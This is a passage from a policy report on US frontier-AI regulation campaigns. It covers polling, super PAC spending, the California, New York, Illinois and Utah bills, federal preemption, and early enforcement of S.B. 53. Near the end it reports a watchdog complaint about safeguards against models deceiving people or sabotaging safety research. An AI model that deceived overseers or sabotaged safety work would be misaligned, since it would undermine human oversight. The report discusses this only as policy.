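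Attacking corporate power fits a demand for binding standards better. Trippenbach and colleagues cite surveys in which 42 per cent of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests in mind and 33 per cent thought they did. But messages about inequality did poorly in their American test except among people aged 25 to 34, and attacks on billionaires may put off Republican legislators whose votes the bill needs.

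### Whether radical groups help moderate ones

A disruptive group can make its moderate allies look reasonable or make the whole cause look unpleasant. Researchers call both outcomes radical flank effects. The best evidence comes from climate and animal rights campaigns, because AI protests have been too small for similar studies.

Social Change Lab surveyed 1,415 British people before and after Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25 motorway around London. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. Something else could have caused both changes, because the survey had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the protests.

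A randomised trial gives firmer evidence about press coverage. Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* compared 2,573 people who were each shown one of 100 real articles about disruptive protests with 649 people who read none. Readers were more likely to name the environment as an important issue. The effects on attitudes were mixed but mostly positive, at least straight after reading.

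Protests that attract attention often make the protesters less popular. *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (Anthropocene Magazine, 2025) describes two experiments in which participants thought disruptive climate activists more immoral than moderate ones and were less willing to support their group. This fits the other findings, because a protest can advance a cause even if people dislike the protesters.

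Animal rights campaigns give more reason for caution. Rogers, Özden and colleagues found that the public paid more attention to the issue after activists disrupted the Grand National horse race in 2023, but other signs were mixed. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* reports that disruptive protests can, in the short term, reduce support for better treatment of animals, though later research suggested that the backlash fades.

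AI safety may be closer to animal rights than to climate in this respect. Most British adults have heard of Friends of the Earth, but few voters anywhere could name a moderate AI safety group. Someone annoyed by a blockade may therefore blame everyone who worries about AI. Social Change Lab thinks the helpful effect is probably strongest in large movements, where people can tell the factions apart. Violence or threats would be far more damaging than a blockade.

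A radical demand doesn't need radical tactics, however. The Sanders-Casar bill makes the FRONTIER Act look moderate without inconveniencing a single motorist.

### Why broad support may be weak

*Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that Gallup found in September 2025 that 80 per cent of US adults wanted the government to "maintain rules for AI safety and data security" even if that meant "developing AI capabilities more slowly". The wording is better than most because it includes a drawback. But it combines safety with data security, so someone worried only about stolen bank details could agree. It also omits higher prices and losing ground to China, which opponents would certainly raise.

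Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) reports that in July 2026, 63 per cent of US voters were more concerned than excited about AI, while 14 per cent were more excited than concerned. These figures show general concern rather than support for any particular law. British opinion looks similar. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* reports that 72 per cent of people surveyed in 2024 said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, ten points more than in the previous survey.

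*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that such support may be shallow. Its survey, conducted in late 2024, covered 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy. Among those who had not read a political message first, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. Across the whole sample, almost 43 per cent said they would sign a petition. When the survey then provided a link to it on Change.org, about 3 per cent of the sample signed, or about one in 14 of those who had said they would.

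Signing in public takes more effort than ticking a box, and these petitions were about jobs and the economy, so the result may not apply exactly to petitions about AI safety. Social Change Lab got a much larger share of people to sign after they had spent time reading about harms. Even so, a campaigner who tells a senator that two-thirds of voters want action should expect the senator to ask how many have written to the office.

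Battiston and colleagues also found that people knew little about the technology. Given three options, only 24 per cent correctly said that chatbots work by prediction. Opinions based on so little knowledge can change quickly. A short pessimistic statement from a fictional politician raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, while an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The optimistic statement and a balanced one also reduced willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points. If industry advertising has a similar effect, it could weaken a campaign without turning people against regulation.

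AI also ranked below war, climate change, unemployment and mental health among people's concerns in a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, which Trippenbach and colleagues reviewed. Public concern about AI has grown since then, but most of the growth that pollsters can measure is in concern about data centres.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (independent committees that can accept donations of any size), opposes strict state rules on AI and wants light federal ones. Its main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, led by two former congressmen, a Democrat and a Republican, supports candidates who favour regulation. Its advocacy arm, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups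 pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates had won, with two races still uncalled, when NDTV Profit reported the results shortly after the election in *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. For comparison, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC spent $166 million and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million.

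| Candidate | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, Democratic primary for a New York House seat | $8 million against, from Leading the Future; $15 million for, from Public First | Lost |
| Darline Graham, Republican, US Senate, South Carolina | $4.8 million for, from Leading the Future and a linked committee | Lost |
| Aaron Flint, Republican, US House, Montana | More than $500,000 for, from Leading the Future; more than $1 million against, from Guardrails Alliance | Lost |
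| Byron Donalds, Republican, governor of Florida | More than $2 million for, from Leading the Future | Won, but came out in favour of state AI rules |

The Bores race was the most important direct contest. Bores had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future targeted him to deter other politicians. He lost, although his supporters spent almost twice as much as the industry did. He was far from the front of a crowded field when the attacks began, and Weigel thought they helped him at first by making him better known. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) rejected the idea that his defeat was a simple victory for super PAC money.

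The victory also lost Leading the Future some support. Brockman dropped a planned gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, and the investor Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. In Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, Nathan Calvin of Encode said that politicians no longer seemed particularly afraid of the group. Calvin is an opponent of the group, but his claim is consistent with a report by Lau and colleagues that more than two dozen House members joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November.

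### What the results say about money

Comparing Leading the Future's win rate of 85 per cent with Public First's 59 per cent means little, because Leading the Future gave widely to candidates in safe seats who would probably have won without its money. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries and that only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested general election races.

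Concentrating on primaries made sense. Kalla and Broockman, who ran the experiment on donors' access to congressional offices, also reviewed 49 field experiments on campaigning. They found that, on average, contact with voters had no effect on their choice of candidate in US general elections. Advertising has a better chance in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels. But nobody ran a controlled test in these races, and the strongest candidates attract both money and votes, so it is hard to tell whether the spending affected the results.

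The advertisements are also poor evidence of what voters think of AI, because most barely mentioned it. Wieder's *'I got crushed'* describes one for Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, that quoted Trump's praise for her, so a voter persuaded by it was not endorsing government evaluators in AI laboratories.

Money might matter more through its effect on politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology industry group, told Fortune (2026) that AI companies may be trying to make an example of candidates. If that worked, some bills would never be introduced, and election results would not show it. A few grateful senators who help to block a bill could also be more useful to Leading the Future than dozens of safe House members. But a candidate can take the help and still support regulation, as Donalds has.

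National politics makes all of these results harder to interpret. Democrats won across the country, including Graham's seat in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that many of the winners campaigned against technology companies, but that political conditions would have favoured them anyway. Public First's successes included Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote state AI laws in California and Colorado. Gaining two members who know how to write such laws is probably worth more to campaigners than any evidence from the win rates.

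### Data centres on the ballot

Voters in ten states voted directly on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, and the industry lost all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Ohio had 21 of the measures. They ranged from bans to advisory votes, and other trackers give slightly different totals because they count different kinds of measure.

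The NBC exit poll asked voters how much data centres mattered to their vote for Congress, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Other outlets say the question also covered AI. Of those polled, 23 per cent called the issue "crucial" and another 33 per cent called it a "major" factor. They were responding to an issue the pollster had raised, and they were more concerned about the economy and petrol prices.

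An exit poll can't show that opposition to data centres changed anyone's vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed having a new data centre nearby but still voted mainly for Republicans. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that in an August survey of 1,000 adults, opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats, even after researchers allowed for party, ideology and background. But Trump had promoted data centres, so some people may have turned against them because they already disliked him.

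When the same survey asked opponents for their reasons, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent their utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or the industry, so the local votes give campaigners little basis for claiming a mandate to license frontier models. Even if a town blocks a data centre, it can be built in another state and used to train the same model.

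Some politicians are nevertheless trying to join the two causes. According to Crowell & Moring, William Lawrence, a Michigan Democrat, ran a successful House campaign based on opposing local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development. That gives frontier AI campaigners a reason to work with local groups, provided they offer something in return, such as support for rules on power bills or for a vote before construction starts.

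## Five campaigns followed from draft to outcome

By December 2026, advocates had taken frontier AI bills to a final decision in four states. They had also spent 18 months resisting federal attempts to override the results.

### California: from S.B. 1047 to S.B. 53

In February 2024 the state senator Scott Wiener introduced S.B. 1047, which went far beyond disclosure. A later version would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, keep the ability to shut the models down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The attorney general could have sued developers that broke these rules.

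Encode, the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund and a Californian economic justice group co-sponsored the bill. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Elon Musk and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi.

That August, Wiener removed a planned state regulator and the threat of perjury charges from the bill, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had asked for some of these changes, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from the computer industry association CCIA, attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and not properly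 based on risk. Newsom had also objected that it covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That can't have been the decisive objection, because a year later he signed S.B. 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), took no position on any bill but set out principles under the motto "trust but verify". In July 2025 Wiener rewrote S.B. 53 to follow the report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the result as much narrower than S.B. 1047. Its analysis also records a 37–0 vote in the state Senate, but that vote is not evidence of support for the rules on safety frameworks, which Wiener added later. When the senators voted, the bill dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing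 cluster.

Encode also co-sponsored the new bill, S.B. 53, and says it negotiated the bill's coverage of models that companies use only internally. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before the final votes, while the California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups opposed it. S.B. 53 never included the earlier bill's duty of care or shutdown requirement, and legislators removed the outside audits in the last weeks.

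Advocates therefore got the disclosure they wanted in 2025, but not the duty to prevent harm that they had sought in 2024. Bullock points out that xAI complies by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only briefly and in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, accepts that many companies were already publishing safety plans, but argues that the real gain is a state government that is learning to regulate AI and can act quickly if Congress doesn't. She also thinks S.B. 1047 made S.B. 53 possible, by getting the governor's attention and teaching advocates to work together. This is plausible, though an advocate would prefer to see a defeat that way.

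### New York: the RAISE Act

New York's bill originally contained a requirement similar to the one Newsom had vetoed. According to LawAI, a legal research group, the bill's two main duties would have required developers spending at least $100 million on training to publish a safety protocol and to put "appropriate" safeguards in place against "unreasonable" risks of a disaster that killed more than 100 people or did more than $1 billion in damage. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the bill would also have barred the release of models that posed certain risks.

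Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill, with help from Encode and the Secure AI Project. Technology companies, investors and some legal scholars opposed it. LawAI replied to the scholars that if such bills failed, the likely result would be worse law or none. California's experience was less bleak than that prediction, since the failure of S.B. 1047 led to a narrower law within a year.

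The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025 with the duty to prevent unreasonable risks still in it, according to *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2025). But a New York governor can sign a bill on the condition that legislators later pass agreed changes, called "chapter amendments". Governor Kathy Hochul could threaten a veto for six months, and California's S.B. 53, signed in September, gave her a ready-made alternative.

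Gluck (2026) finds in an updated comparison that Hochul's chapter amendments brought the act much closer to California's law. They removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. After these changes, OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the law.

New York improved on California by setting a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and letting the Department of Financial Services write some rules of its own. Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator can supervise Californian software companies closely, but the department could at least try to require better safety frameworks. The act still doesn't do the main thing its sponsors wanted, because New York can't use it to stop the release of a model that the company's published tests show is dangerous.

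Hochul signed it on 19 December, eight days after President Trump ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws. The order may have made a law that matched California's more attractive to her.

### Illinois: S.B. 315

The Illinois bill took the text that California and New York had already accepted and added a requirement for an independent auditor. Its sponsor, Democratic State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed a threat from Trump, according to Fortune (2026). Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight* notes that legislators advanced the bill days after Trump cancelled a plan for the federal government to vet frontier models. The cancellation made it harder to argue that Illinois should wait for the federal government to act.

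Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, calls it the third part of what looks like a deliberately coordinated set of state laws. The earlier laws probably helped the bill most, because supporters could tell legislators worried about the burden on companies that those companies already had to do nearly all of it elsewhere. Trump was the bill's most prominent opponent. It is much less clear which companies lobbied for or against the audit.

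There is also no well-documented last-minute deletion like those in California and New York. The most likely concession is the extra year before audits start. Advocates also had to settle for a compliance audit instead of an assessment of adequacy.

Illinois gave advocates what the other two states had refused them, but it is doubtful whether the law will work in practice. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which barely exist for frontier AI, and gives no agency explicit power to write them. Bullock expects that auditors, because the companies pay them, will compete to be the least troublesome. He doesn't blame the drafting, because he thinks no state has the staff to run a complicated audit system for companies based elsewhere.

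### Utah: H.B. 286

Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had worked in sales at Google, proposed rules similar to those California already had. His bill required safety plans and incident reports, with two attractive additions: a right for whistleblowers to sue, and child protection plans for popular chatbots. A House committee approved it without dissent.

On 12 February 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The office also called the bill unfixable, so Fiefia had no obvious amendment to offer in return for the letter's withdrawal. The bill died in the Senate.

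The child protection plans were the popular half of the Utah bill, but they weren't enough to get the other half passed and might have done better alone. Tech Policy Press (2026) counted eight states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control that passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products that year. R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion*, which is hostile to state AI rules, criticises legislators for pairing child safety with frontier rules to get around Trump's order.

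Opposing the White House doesn't seem to have hurt Fiefia. In June he won a primary against a sitting state senator by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, according to Broadband Breakfast. Voters had many reasons to choose between the two men, so this is weak evidence that Republicans in Utah want frontier rules. But he will be in the Senate in 2027 if he wants to try again.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

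In the contest over preemption, campaigners were mostly defending laws they already had or hoped to pass, and their opponents made the first demand. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) describes a clause in that year's budget bill that would have stopped states, cities and counties from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, without putting federal safety rules in their place.

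Senator Ted Cruz led the effort to pass the moratorium in the Senate. Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, child safety groups and musicians opposed it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, agreed a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete the clause. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for deletion once the deal had collapsed. Supporters tried again that autumn to pass it in the annual defence bill, but withdrew the proposal after more protests, according to Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth*.

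Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Alan Butler's privacy group EPIC replied that a president can't cancel state laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. EPIC was right, but an order can still intimidate states. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. Dunne credits the order with narrowing or reversing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas, though not in the three states with frontier laws.

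In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and opposed creating a new federal body to write AI rules. Blackburn tried to win over the sceptics by combining preemption with protections for children, artists and conservative speech (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*).

The Great American AI Act was a more serious bargain. Bullock writes that Jay Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support preemption before Lori Trahan agreed. Trahan said the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her that a bill was needed. In exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, she got national rules on transparency and outside assessment. Her office also promised $100 million a year, up from $15 million, for CAISI, the Commerce Department's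 testing body.

Two industry associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. The leaders of the House Democrats' commission on AI said it could not "serve as the basis for productive dialogue", Hendrix reports. Fiefia was among 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who warned in a letter that companies would use the freeze in court to challenge state laws of all kinds.

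Nobody could say exactly what the freeze covered, because no earlier preemption law had used the phrase "specifically regulating". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said the draft would leave the state frontier laws alone, while Trahan's office listed the same laws among those the draft would "federalise". Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but harmful overall because of the freeze. He also thought most safety advocates would drop their opposition if the bill clearly replaced only the three state frontier laws, and did so with federal equivalents.

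The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, came close to that exchange. It narrowed preemption to new state obligations in three areas (transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting), but it dropped the three-year limit. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the states would lose their powers immediately and permanently, while the federal system of private assessors would take years to build.

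The July text also failed to make the ban on state rules depend on the federal rules staying in force. If a court had struck down the federal transparency duties, for instance on free speech grounds, the states might still have been unable to replace them. One sentence ending preemption wherever the matching federal duty no longer applies would fix this, and campaigners should ask for it in any bill that overrides state law.

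Trahan's revision of 19 November, 16 days after the midterms, made the federal rules a floor, so they would override only weaker state laws. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not signed on, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him. Campaigners gained the floor but may have lost the bill's most important Republican, and with him the best chance of winning Senate votes.

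A floor is also hard to apply when neither law is stricter in every respect. Suppose a state requires developers to report an incident within 24 hours, but only if somebody is injured. The federal rule allows 72 hours but also covers incidents that injure nobody. A judge could reasonably call either rule more protective. Congress could avoid the problem by requiring provisions to be compared one at a time, so that both the shorter deadline and the wider definition apply. It could also state that a company may comply with both laws and must do so wherever possible.

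For now, the state laws stand and there is no federal frontier AI law. If the aim was to keep Congress from cancelling state protections, the campaign has succeeded so far. Advocates who also wanted a national law have only a promising draft and will have to start again in the new Congress.

### The case for one national rule

Companies have better arguments for preemption than the ten-year moratorium suggested. A developer normally trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state in effect sets the rule for people in the other 49, who can't vote there. California and New York already use different deadlines and definitions. Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that such a patchwork has proved costly and confusing with other digital technologies, and that a federal framework is worth having only if it overrides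 state rules.

There is also a constitutional argument. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), written for Andreessen Horowitz, says that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders, and that states can't claim wider powers just because Congress has failed to act. This argument has been weaker since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a Californian law on how farmers raise pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

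Supporters of preemption can also point to Bullock's doubts about state capacity. The Commerce Department could write detailed standards for audits and safety frameworks that Illinois and California can't. But this is equally an argument for a federal law that leaves stronger state rules in place.

The best-known cost estimate comes from Trevor Wagener, CCIA's chief economist. In November 2025 he calculated that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Some $561 billion of that is additional tax revenue, which he expects because businesses would adopt AI faster, as Broadband Breakfast explains. Federal taxes amount to roughly 17 per cent of US economic output, so the implied gain to the economy is:

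extra output = extra tax revenue ÷ tax share of output = $561 billion ÷ 0.17 = about $3.3 trillion

Preemption would have to raise output by that much over the period. The result depends on CCIA's assumptions about how far state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity. If the laws slow adoption half as much as assumed, the projected revenue falls by about half.

The $600 billion estimate also covers state AI laws in general. A rule on hiring software might discourage thousands of employers from using AI, whereas the frontier laws apply to a handful of developers and mostly require them to publish documents and report incidents. Even the July version of the FRONTIER Act would leave such a hiring rule alone. The estimate is therefore of almost no use to a legislator deciding whether to override S.B. 53.

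The number of bills is also a poor measure of the burden. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Commonplace, a conservative magazine, draws on Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, to show that most such laws cover matters like research funding or the state's own use of AI. Of 276 laws enacted between 2023 and 2025, only 33 regulated how private businesses develop or use AI.

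The three frontier laws are more alike still. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them and finds that all three are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. Such support from a free-market think tank is striking, and it shows how far the laws have moved from S.B. 1047. The patchwork could still get worse, because in November Democrats won six more governorships and full control of six more states, whose legislators may each want something different.

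### Testing the usual explanations

The five cases don't neatly fit any of the explanations that people who work on these bills tend to give for success, which are a public incident, a narrower demand, support from a company, sponsors in both parties, or a change of majority.

| Case | What advocates lost | Public incident beforehand? | Narrower than the first demand? | Leading developer in favour? | Lead sponsors | New majority? | Result |
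|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Duty of care and shutdown rule, then outside audits | No | Yes | Anthropic | Democrat | No | Law |
| New York | Ban on unreasonably risky releases | No | Yes | OpenAI and Anthropic, after the changes | Democrats | No | Law |
| Illinois | Probably an earlier start for audits | Only the Mythos announcement | Asked for more than earlier state laws | Unclear | Democrat | No | Law |
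| Utah | The whole bill | No | Modest from the start | Unclear | Republican | No | Failed |
| Preemption | Probably Obernolte's support | Mythos, then the Hugging Face break-in | Yes, by those seeking preemption | Most companies wanted preemption | One from each party until November | Yes | State laws stand; no federal law |

Five cases are too few to establish causes, and these five also aren't independent, because New York copied California, Illinois copied both, and many of the same people worked on all of them. They are also the campaigns that got far enough to be noticed. They can still rule out the simplest versions of each explanation.

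**A public incident** wasn't necessary for the state laws to pass, since all three states had enacted them before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The incident seems to have mattered more in Congress, where Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, cited it the day the bill was introduced. The July text was also stricter than the June draft. But the incident hadn't led to a federal law by December.

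The explanation that narrower demands succeed fits California and New York well. It does not fit Utah, where a modest bill died, or Illinois, where legislators accepted an audit that California had refused a year before. Whether a demand counts as modest evidently depends on what other states have done.

Anthropic and OpenAI were friendlier to bills after legislators had weakened and narrowed them, so it is hard to tell whether the companies' support helped the bills pass or only reflected the removal of the provisions that would have burdened them most. S.B. 1047 failed in 2024 despite Anthropic's qualified support.

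Having sponsors from both parties seems to have mattered little in the states, since Democrats led all three successful bills in states their party controlled. It matters more in Congress because of the 60 votes needed in the Senate. But the one bill here with lead sponsors from both parties, the FRONTIER Act, never reached the House floor, and its sponsors reached agreement by including the preemption clause, which many of the bill's natural supporters opposed.

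The Democrats' election victory can explain only the last step in the fight over preemption. A Republican Senate had rejected the moratorium, and the sponsors had narrowed the freeze well before the election. The floor came just after the victory, which probably made it easier because Trahan no longer needed Republican votes to pass a bill in the next House. But Bullock had reported in July that her office was already open to strengthening other parts of the draft.

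The attitudes of governors and the White House match the outcomes better than any of these. Newsom vetoed one bill, then signed another after his own experts had supplied the principles. Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act, Pritzker signed S.B. 315, and the White House helped defeat H.B. 286. This is partly true by definition, since most bills become law when a governor signs them. Still, advocates in California and New York spent months winning legislative votes for provisions that the governor then removed or vetoed. They might have kept more of those provisions if they had learned the governor's objections before the legislature voted, while they could still bargain.

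## From law to enforcement

The campaigns in California, New York and Illinois ended with a governor's signature, but a new law does little until officials have worked out its details, hired staff and decided whom to pursue. Opponents can weaken it at each of these stages, often without a public vote, and advocates can strengthen it if they still have someone working on it.

| Stage | What is at stake | What advocates can do |
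|---|---|---|
| Budgets and appointments | How many people enforce the law, and who leads them | Testify to budget committees; suggest technical staff |
| Rulemaking | The meaning of the law's vague terms | Send evidence and draft definitions during the comment period |
| Technical standards | Which tests and safeguards are good enough | Put an expert on the working group |
| Guidance | How officials will read the law in doubtful cases | Ask in writing about a specific case |
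| Complaints | Which companies officials investigate | Send them documented violations |
| Court challenges | Whether the law survives | File a brief supporting the government |
| Delay and repeal | Whether the law starts on time, or at all | Keep the original coalition in contact |

Any of these stages can take years. The Institute for Security and Technology points to a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed it, officials still hadn't settled which incidents count. A federal AI law that left "loss of control" undefined could face similar delays.

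Companies usually have more people on this work than non-profits. They already need lawyers and engineers to comply with the law, who can spend weeks on a definition that might save their employer millions. Donors to non-profits often prefer to fund a campaign that ends in a vote. The law professor Kimberly Krawiec counted the meetings that US agencies held while drafting the Volcker rule, which limits speculative trading by banks. Banks, their trade groups and their law firms accounted for about 93 per cent of those meetings. Lobbying over frontier AI rules is likely to be similarly unbalanced, since those rules are also technical and affect a few rich companies.

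### California's first year under S.B. 53

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study published in November 2026, Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues explain S.B. 53 as a response to a dilemma. Legislators may lock in a bad rule if they act early or leave the public exposed if they wait. The law is meant to produce evidence that helps them choose. Companies disclose how they manage risks, officials check these disclosures, and legislators use the results to write better rules.

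By that standard the first year was disappointing. Companies did publish documents. For example, on the day the Illinois House passed S.B. 315, which OpenAI had endorsed, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to match the three state laws, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. But California's law sets no particular standards for these disclosures, as a state Assembly analysis noted before the bill passed, so xAI's much thinner framework also seems to comply.

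When California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) had no official system for reporting incidents, so companies had to use the contact details on its website, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The office later opened a confidential portal for developers and the public. The statute, published by CounselStack, requires the incident form to collect the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. These details are enough to alert officials to an incident, but too limited for them to judge what went wrong.

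A legislative hearing on 10 August, three weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, showed how little the reporting rules had produced (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether any reports had arrived. Jonathan Snow, the Cal OES official responsible for the portal, gave no number. He said OpenAI's incident had not met the reporting threshold, and that the state knew about the summer's incidents because companies had announced them voluntarily. His staff had begun briefing developers on their duties after the incidents and were still writing procedures for handling a serious report.

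Bauer-Kahan concluded that the state would probably learn more from the companies' voluntary accounts than from S.B. 53. According to Mission Local, she also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, which is different from saying that companies were breaking it. If the definition of an incident excludes almost everything that happens, companies could comply fully and still have nothing to report, so an empty portal would not show whether they were complying.

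Some of the law's terms are also unclear. A developer has 15 days to report an incident after it "discovers" one, but S.B. 53 doesn't define the word. Suppose a monitoring system flags suspicious behaviour on 1 March, an engineer reads the alert on 10 March, and an investigation confirms the incident on 1 April. The report could be due on 16 March, 25 March or 16 April. "Deployment", which triggers the duty to publish a transparency report, can also be hard to interpret. Mondaq's article advises companies' lawyers to choose their own definitions of such terms. Unless the state issues guidance, those definitions will become normal practice. An advocate could usefully send Cal OES an example like the one above and ask for a written answer.

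The Carnegie study argues that the choices California makes now will shape its oversight of AI for years. The most important are which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports by urgency. Singer and colleagues recommend building up the organisations that test and assess models, making sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that fully automates AI research.

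### The first complaint

Outsiders soon tried to get S.B. 53 enforced. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a small watchdog that OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework requires special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said the model had reached that risk level but OpenAI didn't seem to have applied the safeguards.

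OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also operate by itself for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified this in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI may have meant this from the start, but a developer that can resolve an ambiguity on the day of a release can nearly always choose the reading that allows the release. California could require companies to publish such interpretations before testing begins, or interpret unclear promises against the company that wrote them, as courts often do with contracts.

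Fortune reported that the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. Only the attorney general can seek the penalties under S.B. 53. The Midas Project couldn't take the matter to court because the law gives the public no right to sue over violations, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes.

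New York City's law on hiring software shows that enforcement can work badly when it relies on complaints. Since July 2023, employers there have had to publish bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers, they found audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used a covered tool, but the law largely leaves that for employers to decide. A later state audit found that the city had received only two complaints in two years. Job applicants rarely know that software has rejected them, so they don't know to complain. People who might one day be harmed by a model that a laboratory uses only internally are also unlikely to know about it. Regulators of frontier AI therefore need to make their own checks instead of waiting for complaints.

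### Suing under older laws

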